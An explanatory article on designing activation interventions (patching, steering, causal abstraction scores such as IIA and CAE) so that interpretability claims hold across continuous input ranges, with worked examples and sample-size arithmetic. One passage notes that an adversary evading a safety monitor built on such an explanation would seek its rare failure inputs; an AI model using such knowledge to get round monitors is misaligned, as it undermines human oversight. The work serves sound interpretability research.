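# Choosing interventions on a model's activations so that causal claims hold across the input space

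## Background: testing an explanation by changing activations

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by working out what its internal parts compute. Such an explanation includes causal claims, for example that one part of the network holds a piece of information and a later part uses it. Researchers test these claims by changing some of the network's activations, the internal values it computes during a run, and comparing the resulting output with the one the explanation predicts. Almost all activations are continuous, so researchers can't try every value, and an explanation can pass every test they run and still fail at values in between. Deciding which interventions to run, and what their results imply about the untested values, is a problem of experimental design, and statisticians have worked on a closely related problem for decades.

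### The parts of a language model

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. The model's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from text to logits.

Most activations pass through one structure, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a vector at each token position that starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP, which works on each position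 separately. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that is still a standard test model, has 12 layers of 12 heads and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. In large models the width can reach tens of thousands.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one head's contribution without replacing the others. The stream also has no preferred axes, since rotating it together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it would not change the model's behavior. There is therefore little reason to expect a concept to correspond to a single coordinate.

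### One patch, step by step

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes fragments like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. This task is called indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

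Suppose a researcher suspects that head 9 in layer 9 (counting from zero) carries the name to the output. Activation patching tests this with three runs.

1. The donor run uses the sentence above. The researcher stores the output of the head at the last token.
2. The base run uses the same sentence with one word changed: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John". The researcher records the logits.
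3. The patched run uses the base sentence again, but when the computation reaches the head at the last token, the stored vector replaces its output. The remaining layers work on the altered stream, and the researcher records the new logits.

The one-word change follows Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, who swap the repeated name so that both sentences remain ordinary examples of the task. Their measure of the effect starts from the logit difference, LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John), and rescales it:

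recovery = (LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_donor − LD_base)

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the donor run's behaviour. For example, suppose the donor run gives +3.56, the base run −3.56 and the patched run −1.78. The recovery is then 1.78/7.12, or 0.25. Repeating this for all 144 heads shows which ones matter.

The choice of logits over probabilities matters because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, components add to the residual stream and so add roughly fixed amounts to the logit difference, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can also be misleading, because a patch that merely damages the model pushes it towards zero. Since the base run favoured "John", this looks like partial recovery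 of "Mary".

The direction of the patch also determines what the test shows. In the example, the donor supplies the behaviour of interest, so the test shows whether the head's output is sufficient to restore it. With the roles reversed, the test shows whether the head's output is necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the usual name-copying heads are knocked out, which makes the usual heads look less necessary than they are. An unchanged output is also hard to interpret, because if the output changes only when two components both carry the donor's information, patching either one alone has no effect. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to patching for non-experts, therefore draws too strong a conclusion when it treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information lies elsewhere.

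### Ablation and steering

Ablation is a cruder intervention that overwrites an activation with a fixed value, usually zero or an average over some set of texts. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, probably because later layers rely on the average value as a constant, so they used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. These averages keep what is common to all such sentences and remove what varies. An ablation can show that a component matters for a task, but it gives little evidence of what the component carries. Patching also has the advantage of setting a component only to values that it takes on some real input, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) mention in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. An average or a row of zeros may be off-distribution, meaning that no ordinary text produces it.

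Steering needs no donor. The researcher picks a direction u, a vector of length 1, and adds a multiple of it to an activation vector h, typically the residual stream at some layer:

h′ = h + αu

The steering coefficient α can be any real number. If a direction separates polite from rude text, the claim under test would be that raising α makes the output steadily more polite.

### When an explanation counts as faithful

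What a patch tests depends on the explanation behind it. For the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues propose a short algorithm that finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. This is a high-level explanation, a small causal model with its own variables, such as "the repeated name". To test it, a researcher must also specify which part of the network's activations corresponds to each variable, which is called an alignment. For example, the researcher might match "the repeated name" to the joint output of a few heads in the middle layers.

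Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general condition for such an explanation to be faithful. Write N for the network, H for the explanation, i for an intervention on the network and ω(i) for the matching intervention on the explanation. Let τ be the translation, fixed by the alignment, from the network's activations to the values of the explanation's variables. For every input x and every intervention i that has a match,

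τ(N_i(x)) = H_ω(i)(τ(x))

Intervention and translation must commute, meaning that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the explanation. In the indirect-object case, setting the variable "the repeated name" to its value in the donor sentence changes the algorithm's answer, and patching the matched heads from the same donor must change the network's answer in the same way.

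Real networks seldom meet the condition exactly, so researchers report a graded version called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patching trials in which the network gives the output that the explanation predicts. Formally, IIA is an average over an intervention distribution, which is a rule for drawing the trials, and the score means little unless that distribution is specified. IIA compares only outputs, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes, so it does not check the explanation's intermediate variables or its causal graph.

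### Finding the alignment by training

An explanation can fail because the alignment is wrong. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network small enough to work by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and computes

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°
h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

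The model outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The obvious explanation has one true-or-false variable for each input and outputs their conjunction.

Suppose a researcher matches the first variable to h₁, then patches h₁ using (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the donor. The explanation predicts "true", since both variables are now true. But h₁ = 0.60 from the donor and h₂ = 0.94 from the base add up to 1.54, and the network outputs "false", so the condition fails. If the researcher first rotates the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20°, the new coordinates y₁ and y₂ equal the two inputs exactly. Patching y₁ and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88 and the output "true". Every other patch also gives the output the explanation predicts.

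In a real network nobody knows the angle. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues propose, finds it by training. The network and the explanation stay frozen. Gradient descent adjusts only a rotation, so that patches in the rotated space produce the outputs the explanation predicts. If the columns of a matrix A are k perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the chosen subspace, the patch is

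h′ = h_base + AAᵀ(h_donor − h_base)

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes DAS similarly, as a search for a low-rank orthogonal matrix. When k is 1, the formula reduces to steering along a direction u with coefficient α = u · (h_donor − h_base). A one-dimensional patch is therefore steering with a coefficient determined by the choice of prompts.

DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. A brute-force search for the best match to whole groups of neurons reached 0.60. Mueller and colleagues also found that DAS was the best of the methods they compared for locating causal variables. However, Geiger and colleagues measured the 1.00 on the data they used to train the rotation. When they ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance, IIA rose once the hidden layer was much larger than the input, because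 a big enough random space contains directions that happen to work. In a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another, a variable meaning "this word entails that one" scored perfectly, but they then found that its subspace split almost perfectly into two separate records of which words were present. Because a learned alignment is a fitted model, it needs testing on interventions that were not used to fit it.

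### Why continuous variables are harder

When variables and inputs are few and discrete, one can test every possible intervention and need not infer anything about untested cases. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues do this for a version of the equality task with three shapes and four input slots, which gives 3⁴ = 81 inputs. There are 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and donor for patching a single variable, and 81³ = 531,441 for patching both variables from separate donors. Their code checks that the commuting condition holds in every case.

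Testing every pair of prompts is impractical even for simple tasks involving numbers. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, asked Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, whether an amount such as $3.50 lay between two stated prices. With all figures between 0.00 and 9.99 and the two prices 2.50 to 7.50 apart, there are about 250 million possible prompts and some 6 × 10¹⁶ pairs of base and donor, so any IIA on this task comes from a sample. Explanations with true-or-false variables ("the amount is above the lower price") scored at or above the model's own accuracy on the task, 0.85. An explanation built on a continuous variable, the mid-point between the two prices, peaked at around 0.72, against about 0.60 for a random rotation. The most likely explanation is that Alpaca does not compute the mid-point. This result does not show that continuous explanations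 fail in general, and researchers have tried relatively few of them. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, observe that earlier interventions on language models mostly targeted discrete features such as grammatical number. They edited a continuous feature, a verb's tendency to occur with one sentence structure rather than another, and found that the edits systematically shifted the model's preferences.

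Even a true-or-false variable is encoded in continuous activations. In the 20° network, y₁ is only ever 0 or 1 on real inputs, and all 16 pairs of base and donor agree with the explanation, so IIA is 100%. When y₁ is steered to values in between, with y₂ held at 1, the output switches from "false" to "true" at 0.94, well past the midpoint. Trials at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all return "false" and the trial at 1 returns "true", so these five results show only that the switch lies somewhere between 0.75 and 1. The perfect IIA doesn't locate it either, because the alignment assigns no meaning to values that real inputs never produce. A finer grid would solve the problem for one coefficient, but with ten coefficients, a grid of only five values each needs 5¹⁰ trials, nearly ten million, for a single prompt.

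### The computer experiment

Engineers and physicists face the same difficulty with simulations. A program that models airflow over a wing may take hours per run, have a dozen continuous inputs, and always return the same output for the same inputs. Statisticians call the study of such a program a computer experiment. Repeating a run gives no new information, so experimenters use different inputs for each run, and the chosen set of inputs is called the design. They then fit an emulator to the results. This is a fast statistical model that predicts the program's output at untried inputs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

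A neural network with a fixed prompt and a fixed intervention is a function of this kind. Its inputs are the prompt, layer, direction and coefficient, its output is a logit difference, and the same inputs give the same output every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. One run of GPT-2 small takes very little compute, so the difficulty there is the number of combinations to test. With a large model, each run also takes a lot of compute. The match is less close when the outcome is generated text, because a model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. The same intervention can then produce a polite answer on one run and a rude one on the next. Repeating a run therefore gives new information, and the experimenter has to divide the compute budget between new interventions and more samples from old ones.

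## Stating the claim, and how a sample can miss its failures

A researcher has to decide what the interventions should establish before choosing which ones to run. Published claims often lack the necessary detail. For example, "These heads carry the repeated name" does not specify which prompts it covers, which donors to use or how large an error would count against it. Two researchers can test that claim in different ways and get opposite answers, even if both measure correctly.

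### What an intervention experiment supports

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) recommend that interpretability researchers adopt two habits from causal inference. Researchers should name the estimand, which is the exact quantity an experiment aims to estimate, and the intervention class, which is the set of manipulations the claim covers. The paper also sorts claims using Judea Pearl's ladder, which has three levels. The lowest level covers associations, for example that some activation correlates with the model refusing a request. The middle level covers interventions, for example that changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. The top level covers counterfactuals about one particular run, for example that a certain change would have made the model refuse on that prompt.

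Evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Suppose a researcher overwrites an activation and the model refuses more often. This supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the activation is the model's refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to untested jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

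In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. One common pattern was generalising from a single distribution of prompts. They judged the strength of each claim by its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", but many researchers use these verbs loosely by convention, so the figure is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of wrong findings.

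Counterfactuals are easier to observe in a neural network than in medicine, where nobody can give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with a change and see its effect. But any claim about interventions that nobody has run is still an inference from a sample.

### The parts of a claim

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a general form for the scores that researchers report. Draw an input X from an input distribution D, and an intervention I from an intervention distribution Π. Apply the intervention to the network and the matching one to the explanation, and compute their disagreement Z, a number between 0 and 1. Then

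fidelity = 1 − E[Z]

where E is the average over both draws. IIA is the case where Z is 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 if they agree. The recovery score from activation patching has the same form once the researcher clips it to lie between 0 and 1, except that one reports its average directly.

A score of this kind is a property of the network, the explanation and the two distributions together. A complete claim therefore has to specify:

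- the variables of the explanation, their alignment with the network's activations, and the parts of the network that the explanation treats as irrelevant
- the range of values that each variable may take
- the input and intervention distributions, including how many variables change at once
- the score that measures disagreement
- the tolerance, meaning the largest disagreement that still counts as agreement
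- whether the claim concerns the mean over the distribution or the worst case in the range

A causal claim should include the details of the intervention because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, a measured effect may depend on where a patch comes from, how the researcher inserts it and how strong it is, as well as on the variable under study.

### An example with two coefficients

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A researcher steers a model along two directions at one layer, using the coefficients a and b. Each runs from 0, which leaves the activation alone, to 1, the strongest push of interest. The prompt is fixed, and the output y is a logit difference. According to the explanation, only the first direction matters:

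y = 2a

The network in fact computes

y = 2a − 3·max(0, a + b − 1.5)

The formulas give the same output when a + b is at most 1.5. Above 1.5, the two pushes interfere and the output drops below the prediction. The explanation fails in a triangle in the upper right of the unit square, with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1). Its two short sides have length 0.5, so its area is 0.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.125, or 12.5% of the range.

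Inside the triangle, the error is 3(a + b − 1.5). It is zero along the edge a + b = 1.5 and largest at (1, 1), where the explanation predicts 2 and the network outputs 0.5, an error of 1.5. The average of a linear function over a triangle equals the average of its values at the three corners, so the mean error inside the triangle is (0 + 0 + 1.5)/3 = 0.5. Over the whole square, the mean error is 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625.

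Now suppose the researcher varies one coefficient at a time, first raising a with b at 0 and then raising b with a at 0. The sum a + b never exceeds 1, so every trial agrees with the explanation. A million such trials would give a fidelity of 1.00 and miss the failure. Starting from the middle of the square would miss it too, because changing one coefficient from (0.5, 0.5) brings the sum to at most 1.5.

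Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for a set of hypotheses that cannot be distinguished using the available interactions. Their example is two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart only with a magnet, not by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up. For a researcher who changes one coefficient at a time, y = 2a and the network's true formula are in the same equivalence class. More trials of the same kind can't distinguish them, but a single trial with both coefficients near 1 can.

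Random draws do find the failure. If the researcher draws a and b uniformly and independently, each trial has a 12.5% chance of landing in the triangle, and the chance that n trials all miss it is 0.875ⁿ. This drops below 5% at n = 23. For a failure that covers a share p of the draws, the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A hit may land near the edge of the triangle, however, where the error is tiny. The share of the square in which the error exceeds a tolerance t is (0.5 − t/3)²/2. At t = 0.75, half the largest error, this is 3.1%, and the researcher needs 95 draws for 95% confidence of a hit. Seeing an error within 10% of the largest one, with the same confidence, takes 2,396 draws. Twenty-three trials are likely to reveal that the explanation fails somewhere, but they give a poor estimate of how large the error can get.

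The result also depends on which values of a and b the researcher considers typical. Suppose ordinary text rarely expresses both directions strongly, so only 1% of natural inputs fall in the triangle. Measured as the share of trials in exact agreement, fidelity is then 0.99 under the natural distribution and 0.875 under the uniform one. A researcher who samples natural inputs needs 299 draws for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

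| How the researcher draws a and b | Share in exact agreement | Mean error | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a uniform, b fixed at 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| both uniform | 0.875 | 0.0625 | 1.5 |
| natural inputs, 1% in the triangle and evenly spread there | 0.990 | 0.005 | 1.5 |

All three rows describe the same network and explanation. A researcher who reported "fidelity 0.99" and one who reported "fidelity 0.875" would not contradict each other.

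### The mean and the worst case

In the table, the mean error is more than ten times smaller under the natural distribution than under the uniform one, because the mean depends on how often each intervention comes up. The largest error stays the same, since it depends only on which interventions can come up.

Theorists have used both worst-case and average measures of an explanation's error. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, define the error as the supremum, roughly the maximum, over a stated set of interventional comparisons. They want a robust, worst-case evaluation, but mention the mean and a weighted average as alternatives for other purposes. Several later methods average over interventions. Averages are easier to estimate from samples, and their weights can reflect how likely each intervention is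 or how many resources it requires.

Zennaro and colleagues could compute a maximum because every variable in their models has finitely many values. On a continuous range, the largest error in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum. In the two-coefficient example, 23 uniform draws might give a largest error of 0.6, but the sample would not rule out an error of 1.5 or 15 at an untested point. An upper bound requires an extra assumption, such as a limit on how fast the error can change. For an average of bounded scores, random sampling is enough to limit how far the estimate is likely to be off.

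The claim a researcher needs depends on how it will be used. A mean reasonably summarizes how a model usually works. It is a poor basis for a safety monitor that relies on the explanation, because someone trying to evade the monitor would search for inputs where the explanation fails, even if ordinary users rarely produce them.

A low error also means little if the explanation makes few claims. In an example from Zennaro and colleagues, a laboratory wants to simplify a model of smoking and lung cancer. A two-variable version, in which smoking affects a health index, has an error of about 0.385. A one-variable version has an error of exactly 0, because it contains no cause and effect that could be wrong. A claim therefore has to name its variables along with its score.

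### How the intervention distribution changes the score

The gap between 0.99 and 0.875 comes from invented numbers, but real networks show larger gaps. Asiaee trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, then built simplified versions to serve as explanations of it, each keeping only some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. Each trial takes two images and, with probability p for each retained unit, replaces the unit's activation on one image with its activation on the other. It then checks whether the original and simplified networks still predict the same digit.

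The swap probability p is part of the intervention distribution. With 256 retained units, a trial swaps about 26 of them at p = 0.1 and about 128 at p = 0.5. One simplified version, which drops the units whose activations vary least, had a fidelity of 0.990 at p = 0.1 and 0.689 at p = 0.5. Another, which merges units by a learned formula, fell from 0.984 to 0.559. With 128 retained units, merging scored higher than dropping at p = 0.1 (0.956 to 0.917), but the two were indistinguishable at p = 0.5 (0.483 and 0.493). Whether one explanation looks better than another can therefore depend on the intervention distribution.

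In a separate sensitivity experiment, Asiaee used four swap probabilities and three measures of disagreement: whether the predicted digits differ, a clipped KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), and a clipped squared distance. For swap probabilities up to 0.2, fidelity was between 0.94 and 0.99 on all three measures, and the differences were within the margin of error. At 0.5, fidelity was 0.674 by predicted digit and 0.578 by KL divergence, and Asiaee's confidence bounds for these averages no longer overlapped. One plausible reason is that a heavily mixed hidden state can change the predicted probabilities without changing the top prediction.

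The values 0.674 and 0.98 measure fidelity under different interventions, so neither is the true fidelity. A swap probability of 0.1 tests the explanation under mild changes. At 0.5, half of the retained hidden state comes from another image, and the network may never produce such a state by itself, so it is debatable whether a failure there should count. Asiaee recommends reporting results for a few intervention distributions, from weak to strong. Readers can then see where the explanation starts to fail, which a single number would not show.

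Clipping errors also affects mean and worst-case claims differently. Asiaee's guarantees require scores between 0 and 1, so a researcher has to clip or rescale larger errors. In the two-coefficient example, clipping the error at 1 lowers the mean only from 0.0625 to 0.060, but lowers the largest error from 1.5 to 1.

### Causal Abstraction Error

Besides comparing only outputs, IIA usually doesn't touch the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. No choice of distribution over the explanation's own variables can close either gap. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, propose a score that covers both, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). For a single trial it compares the explanation's variables with the network's, after translation through the alignment:

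error = D(explanation's values after the intervention, translated network values after the matching intervention)

D is any measure of distance, and the variables it compares can include intermediate ones. CAE aggregates these errors over inputs and interventions, by either a mean or a supremum. Méloux and colleagues use the mean in all their experiments because they can estimate it by sampling.

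There are two ways to draw the interventions. Top-down sampling picks how many of the explanation's variables to change, which ones, and a value for each, all uniformly at random, and then draws network activations that correspond to those values. Bottom-up sampling draws the network's activations directly and translates them into values of the explanation's variables. A correct explanation has zero error either way, but a wrong one can have a different error under each method.

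For example, suppose a gene has activity levels 0, 1 and 2, and an explanation counts it as "on" only at level 2. Drawing uniformly over the explanation's two values (top-down sampling) turns the gene on half of the time, while drawing uniformly over the three levels turns it on a third of the time. If the explanation is wrong only when the gene is on, top-down sampling gives the higher error. But many network states can correspond to one value of a variable, and Zennaro and colleagues note that spreading the draws evenly over all of them may be physically meaningless.

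CAE also intervenes on the variables that the explanation leaves out. In some trials, the sampler overwrites them with random values: Gaussian noise for continuous variables, small shifts for integers and fresh draws for true-or-false variables. These variables are irrelevant under the explanation, so any change in the translated output counts as error.

In the two-coefficient example, the explanation y = 2a leaves out b. A test that changes only a keeps b at 0 and finds no error at any value of a. If the researcher draws a uniformly in every trial and also draws b uniformly in half of them, 6.25% of trials land in the triangle, and 47 trials give a 95% chance that at least one does. Changing b alone also finds no error, so the test works only if it changes a and b in the same trial.

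### A benchmark with known answers

Checking a score like CAE requires explanations that are known to be right or wrong, which we don't have for real language models. Méloux and colleagues therefore assembled ten simulated systems with accepted high-level explanations. They include a gas of 128 particles, explained by the ideal gas law; a simulation of individual predators and prey, explained by the standard population equations; a gene network; a magnet; two models of heat flow; two electronic circuits; and the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor. Only one is a neural network, a small transformer they produced with Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights, so the program is the correct explanation.

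For each system, they also made invalid versions by damaging the system, the explanation or the alignment, and then compared more than thirty scores. Many scores measure how well the explanation predicts outputs, how its sensitivity to inputs compares with the system's, or how much information the two share. None of these reliably separated valid from invalid explanations. Scores based on causal abstraction did best, and CAE passed every test.

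The ten systems provide little evidence about intervening on left-out variables. Most of them have no such variables, so CAE gets the same score with or without this step, up to sampling noise. The evidence comes mainly from six smaller experiments, each with an error that ordinary observation cannot reveal.

| Experiment | What the system does | What is wrong with the explanation | IIA | CAE without left-out variables | Full CAE |
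|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden confounder | a resource level scales the final number of prey | omits the resource | missed | missed | detected |
| 2. Backup path | a second route to the output opens when exactly one of two extra variables is on | treats both extra variables as irrelevant | missed | missed | detected |
| 3. Wrong intermediate | m = 2x, z = m + 3 | has m = 3x, z = ⅔m + 3 | missed | detected | detected |
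| 4. Spurious mediator | x affects m and y separately | has x affect y through m | detected | detected | detected |
| 5. Unreachable state | m is only ever 0 or 2, though 1 and 3 are possible | wrong only at m = 1 | detected | detected | detected |
| 6. Wrong causal direction | x affects y through m | has x affect m and y separately | missed | detected | detected |

IIA is perfect in experiment 3 despite the error, because it compares only the outputs of the system and the explanation, which agree for every pair of base and donor. Patching m from a donor with input x′ sets m to 2x′ in the system and 3x′ in the explanation. The system then outputs 2x′ + 3, and the explanation outputs ⅔ · 3x′ + 3, which is the same number. CAE also compares the intermediate variable, which at x = 1 is 2 in the system and 3 in the explanation.

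The IIA results that Méloux and colleagues report for experiments 5 and 6 are the opposite of what ordinary patching should give. In experiment 5, real donors supply only m = 0 or m = 2, so patching should miss an error at m = 1, yet IIA is reported to detect it. In experiment 6, patching m changes the system's output but not the explanation's, so patching should detect the mismatch, yet IIA is reported to miss it. Their implementation of IIA therefore probably differs from patching with real donors, which makes the benchmark stronger evidence for what CAE detects than for what IIA would miss in practice.

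Experiment 5 also shows a drawback of intervening on left-out variables, since full CAE needed more trials than the version without this step. Random changes to these variables sometimes pushed the system into the same unreachable region, which raised the correct explanation's error closer to that of the wrong one.

Another reason for caution is that Méloux and colleagues designed both the score and the tests it passes, and they suggest that future versions might include blind evaluations. CAE also takes the alignment as given, so an alignment complicated enough to fit anything can still pass. And because Méloux and colleagues average the errors, an explanation can have a low score and still fail severely on some inputs. They count a normalised score of up to 0.10 as valid. In the two-coefficient example, dividing the mean error of 0.0625 by the explanation's output range of 2 gives about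 0.03, so the explanation would pass easily even though it is off by three quarters of that range at (1, 1).

### Why thirty interventions can be enough

For most of the systems, Méloux and colleagues could tell valid from invalid explanations almost every time with about 30 sampled interventions. The gas needed more because its simulated measurements are noisy. Thirty was enough even for some large systems because most of the invalid explanations are wrong often. If each independent draw has a 9.5% chance of exposing a failure, thirty draws have about a 95% chance of exposing it at least once, and most of the invalid explanations fail far more often than that. One of them replaces "exactly one input is on" with "at least one input is on" in a two-input circuit, so it is wrong for one of the four input combinations. Another reverses the order in a ranking program and is wrong on every list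 of distinct numbers.

Rarer failures are much easier to miss. The chance that at least one of thirty draws will land in the triangle in the two-coefficient example is 98%. The chance of finding a failure falls to 26% if it occurs on 1% of draws, and to 3% if it occurs on 0.1%. A researcher needs 2,995 draws for a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs on 0.1% of them.

Méloux and colleagues tested this relationship with compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a sequence. The correct explanation gives each number a rank equal to how many others in the sequence are smaller. The wrong explanation differs only when the first number is the smallest, and then it gives that number the highest rank instead of the lowest. In a random sequence of ℓ distinct numbers, this happens with probability 1/ℓ. They calculated that detecting the error with 95% power takes about 2.5ℓ interventions,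 and measurements at nine lengths between 2 and 15 closely followed the predicted line. The formula for a single hit gives similar values of 5 draws for a sequence of 2 and 29 for a sequence of 10.

They conclude that detecting an error on a fraction p of inputs takes on the order of 1/p interventions, however deep or wide the model is. A larger model therefore doesn't need more trials for the same p, although each trial takes more compute. But p can shrink quickly as an explanation covers more variables. If an explanation fails only when ten coefficients are all in the upper half of their ranges, uniform draws hit the failure once in 1,024 trials on average, and a 95% chance of at least one hit takes 3,067 trials.

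The researcher doesn't know p in advance, either. Thirty trials without a failure are good evidence against failures that cover a tenth or more of the intervention distribution, but weak evidence against much rarer ones. The benchmark's creators also had a valid explanation of each system to compare scores with. Someone testing a single explanation of a language model has no such reference, and must decide whether a small error comes from noise, from a rough but useful approximation, or from part of a larger failure.

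### Covering a family of distributions

If the score depends on the distribution, one response is to require that an explanation hold up under many distributions at once. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, do this for the inputs. They use the word environment for the distribution of the random inputs that drive a causal model. Earlier methods learned an alignment from one environment and implicitly assumed that it would stay the same. Requiring agreement in every possible environment is the opposite extreme, and would take data that nobody can collect. Felekis and colleagues require agreement in all environments within some distance ε of the observed one:

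minimise over T: the maximum over ρ within ε of the data of E_ι[error(T, ρ, ι)]

T is the alignment, a matrix that translates low-level variables into high-level ones. ρ is the environment, which covers both models, and E_ι is the average over interventions. The training algorithm alternates between shifting the data, within the allowed distance, to make the error as large as possible and adjusting T to reduce that error. With ε = 0, this is ordinary training on the observed data.

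The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. In the version that Felekis and colleagues use, moving a share m of the probability by a distance d adds m·d² to a total that may not exceed ε². In the two-coefficient example, suppose a and b measure how strongly ordinary prompts express the two directions, and 20% of prompts sit at (0.7, 0.7). That point is 0.071 away from the line where the explanation starts to fail. Moving these prompts across the line adds 0.2 × 0.071², or about 0.001, so any ε above 0.032 allows an environment in which fidelity is 0.79 instead of 0.99. The average over natural inputs doesn't show that 20% of them are this close to a failure.

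The experimental results are mixed. Felekis and colleagues tested alignments from images of coloured digits to a set of 64 summary variables, with noise added to every image. The robust method had an average error of 215 with the ε that their theory prescribes, and 48 with the ε that performed best. The same method without robustness had an error of 22,201, and the best competing method had an error of 471. On data from battery manufacturing the advantage was small, with errors of 297 and 268 for the two choices of ε against 320, and standard deviations of around 150. In a simulated lung-cancer model where some interventions had the wrong high-level counterpart, the prescribed ε gave a larger error than the method without robustness, 459 against 306, and the best-performing ε only matched it. In the linear simulations, robustness slightly reduced accuracy when the environment didn't change.

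Nobody appears to have applied this method to a language model's activations, and doing so would be difficult. The method handles only linear alignments, and it assumes the researcher already knows both causal graphs and which interventions on one correspond to which on the other. The theory also becomes uninformative in high dimensions. The ε needed to cover the true environment shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d the number of variables. Halving ε therefore takes 2^d times as much data, which is 8 times as much for three variables but an impossible amount for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream. A researcher would have to apply the method to a few coefficients instead of the full activation vector.

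Robustness to the environment also doesn't protect against rare failures among the interventions. The formula takes the maximum only over environments, and within each environment it still averages over interventions. An intervention with a weight of 1% adds only 1% of its error to the total, even if it fails badly. The definition from Felekis and colleagues also allows a maximum over interventions, but they chose the average because it is easier to compute.

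## Choosing directions and ranges that keep activations realistic

The two-coefficient example started with two directions already chosen. In a real model, a researcher has to choose directions in an activation space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, then decide how far to push along each one. Pushing too far can put the network in a state that no text would produce, but a push that is too short may miss failures.

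### Reducing thousands of dimensions to a few

Testing every combination of just two values per coordinate in GPT-2 small's residual stream would take 2^768 runs, about 10^231. Even fitting a single direction to data is unreliable at full width. Zhou and colleagues, who edited the graded preferences of verbs, worked mainly with Llama-2-13B, whose residual stream is 5,120 numbers wide. They had 2,200 numerically labelled activation vectors. A linear formula with 5,121 adjustable coefficients can reproduce almost any set of 2,200 labels exactly, including random ones, so a perfect fit would not be evidence that the direction tracks the labelled property.

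They therefore began with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Keeping the top 50 components reduces each vector to 50 numbers and limits edits to directions in which the activations vary.

The reduction also narrows the claim to movement along a few directions, with the rest of the activation left as the prompt set it. The experiment will miss any failure that appears only when the activation moves in a discarded direction, just as the failure of y = 2a went unseen while b stayed at 0. PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, so it can discard a direction along which activations barely move but to which later layers are very sensitive. One way to check for this is to patch everything except the chosen directions, using a donor that differs only in the variable under study. If the output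 changes, the discarded part carries some of that variable.

### The smallest edit that reaches a target value

The method that Zhou and colleagues propose for a graded variable has four steps.

1. Reduce each activation vector to its coordinates along the top principal components, and rescale every coordinate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Call the result z.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the variable from z, in the form η = β₀ + β · z. If the variable has no limits, η is the variable itself. If it lies between 0 and 1, η is a transformed version, such as the log-odds ln(y/(1 − y)), which keeps predictions inside the range.
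3. Choose a target value, convert it to the same scale as η\*, and add to z the edit

   Δz = (η\* − η) β_S / ‖β_S‖²

   where S is the set of components that the edit may change and β_S holds their coefficients.
4. Undo the rescaling and the PCA to get an edited activation vector, and use it in the model in place of the original.

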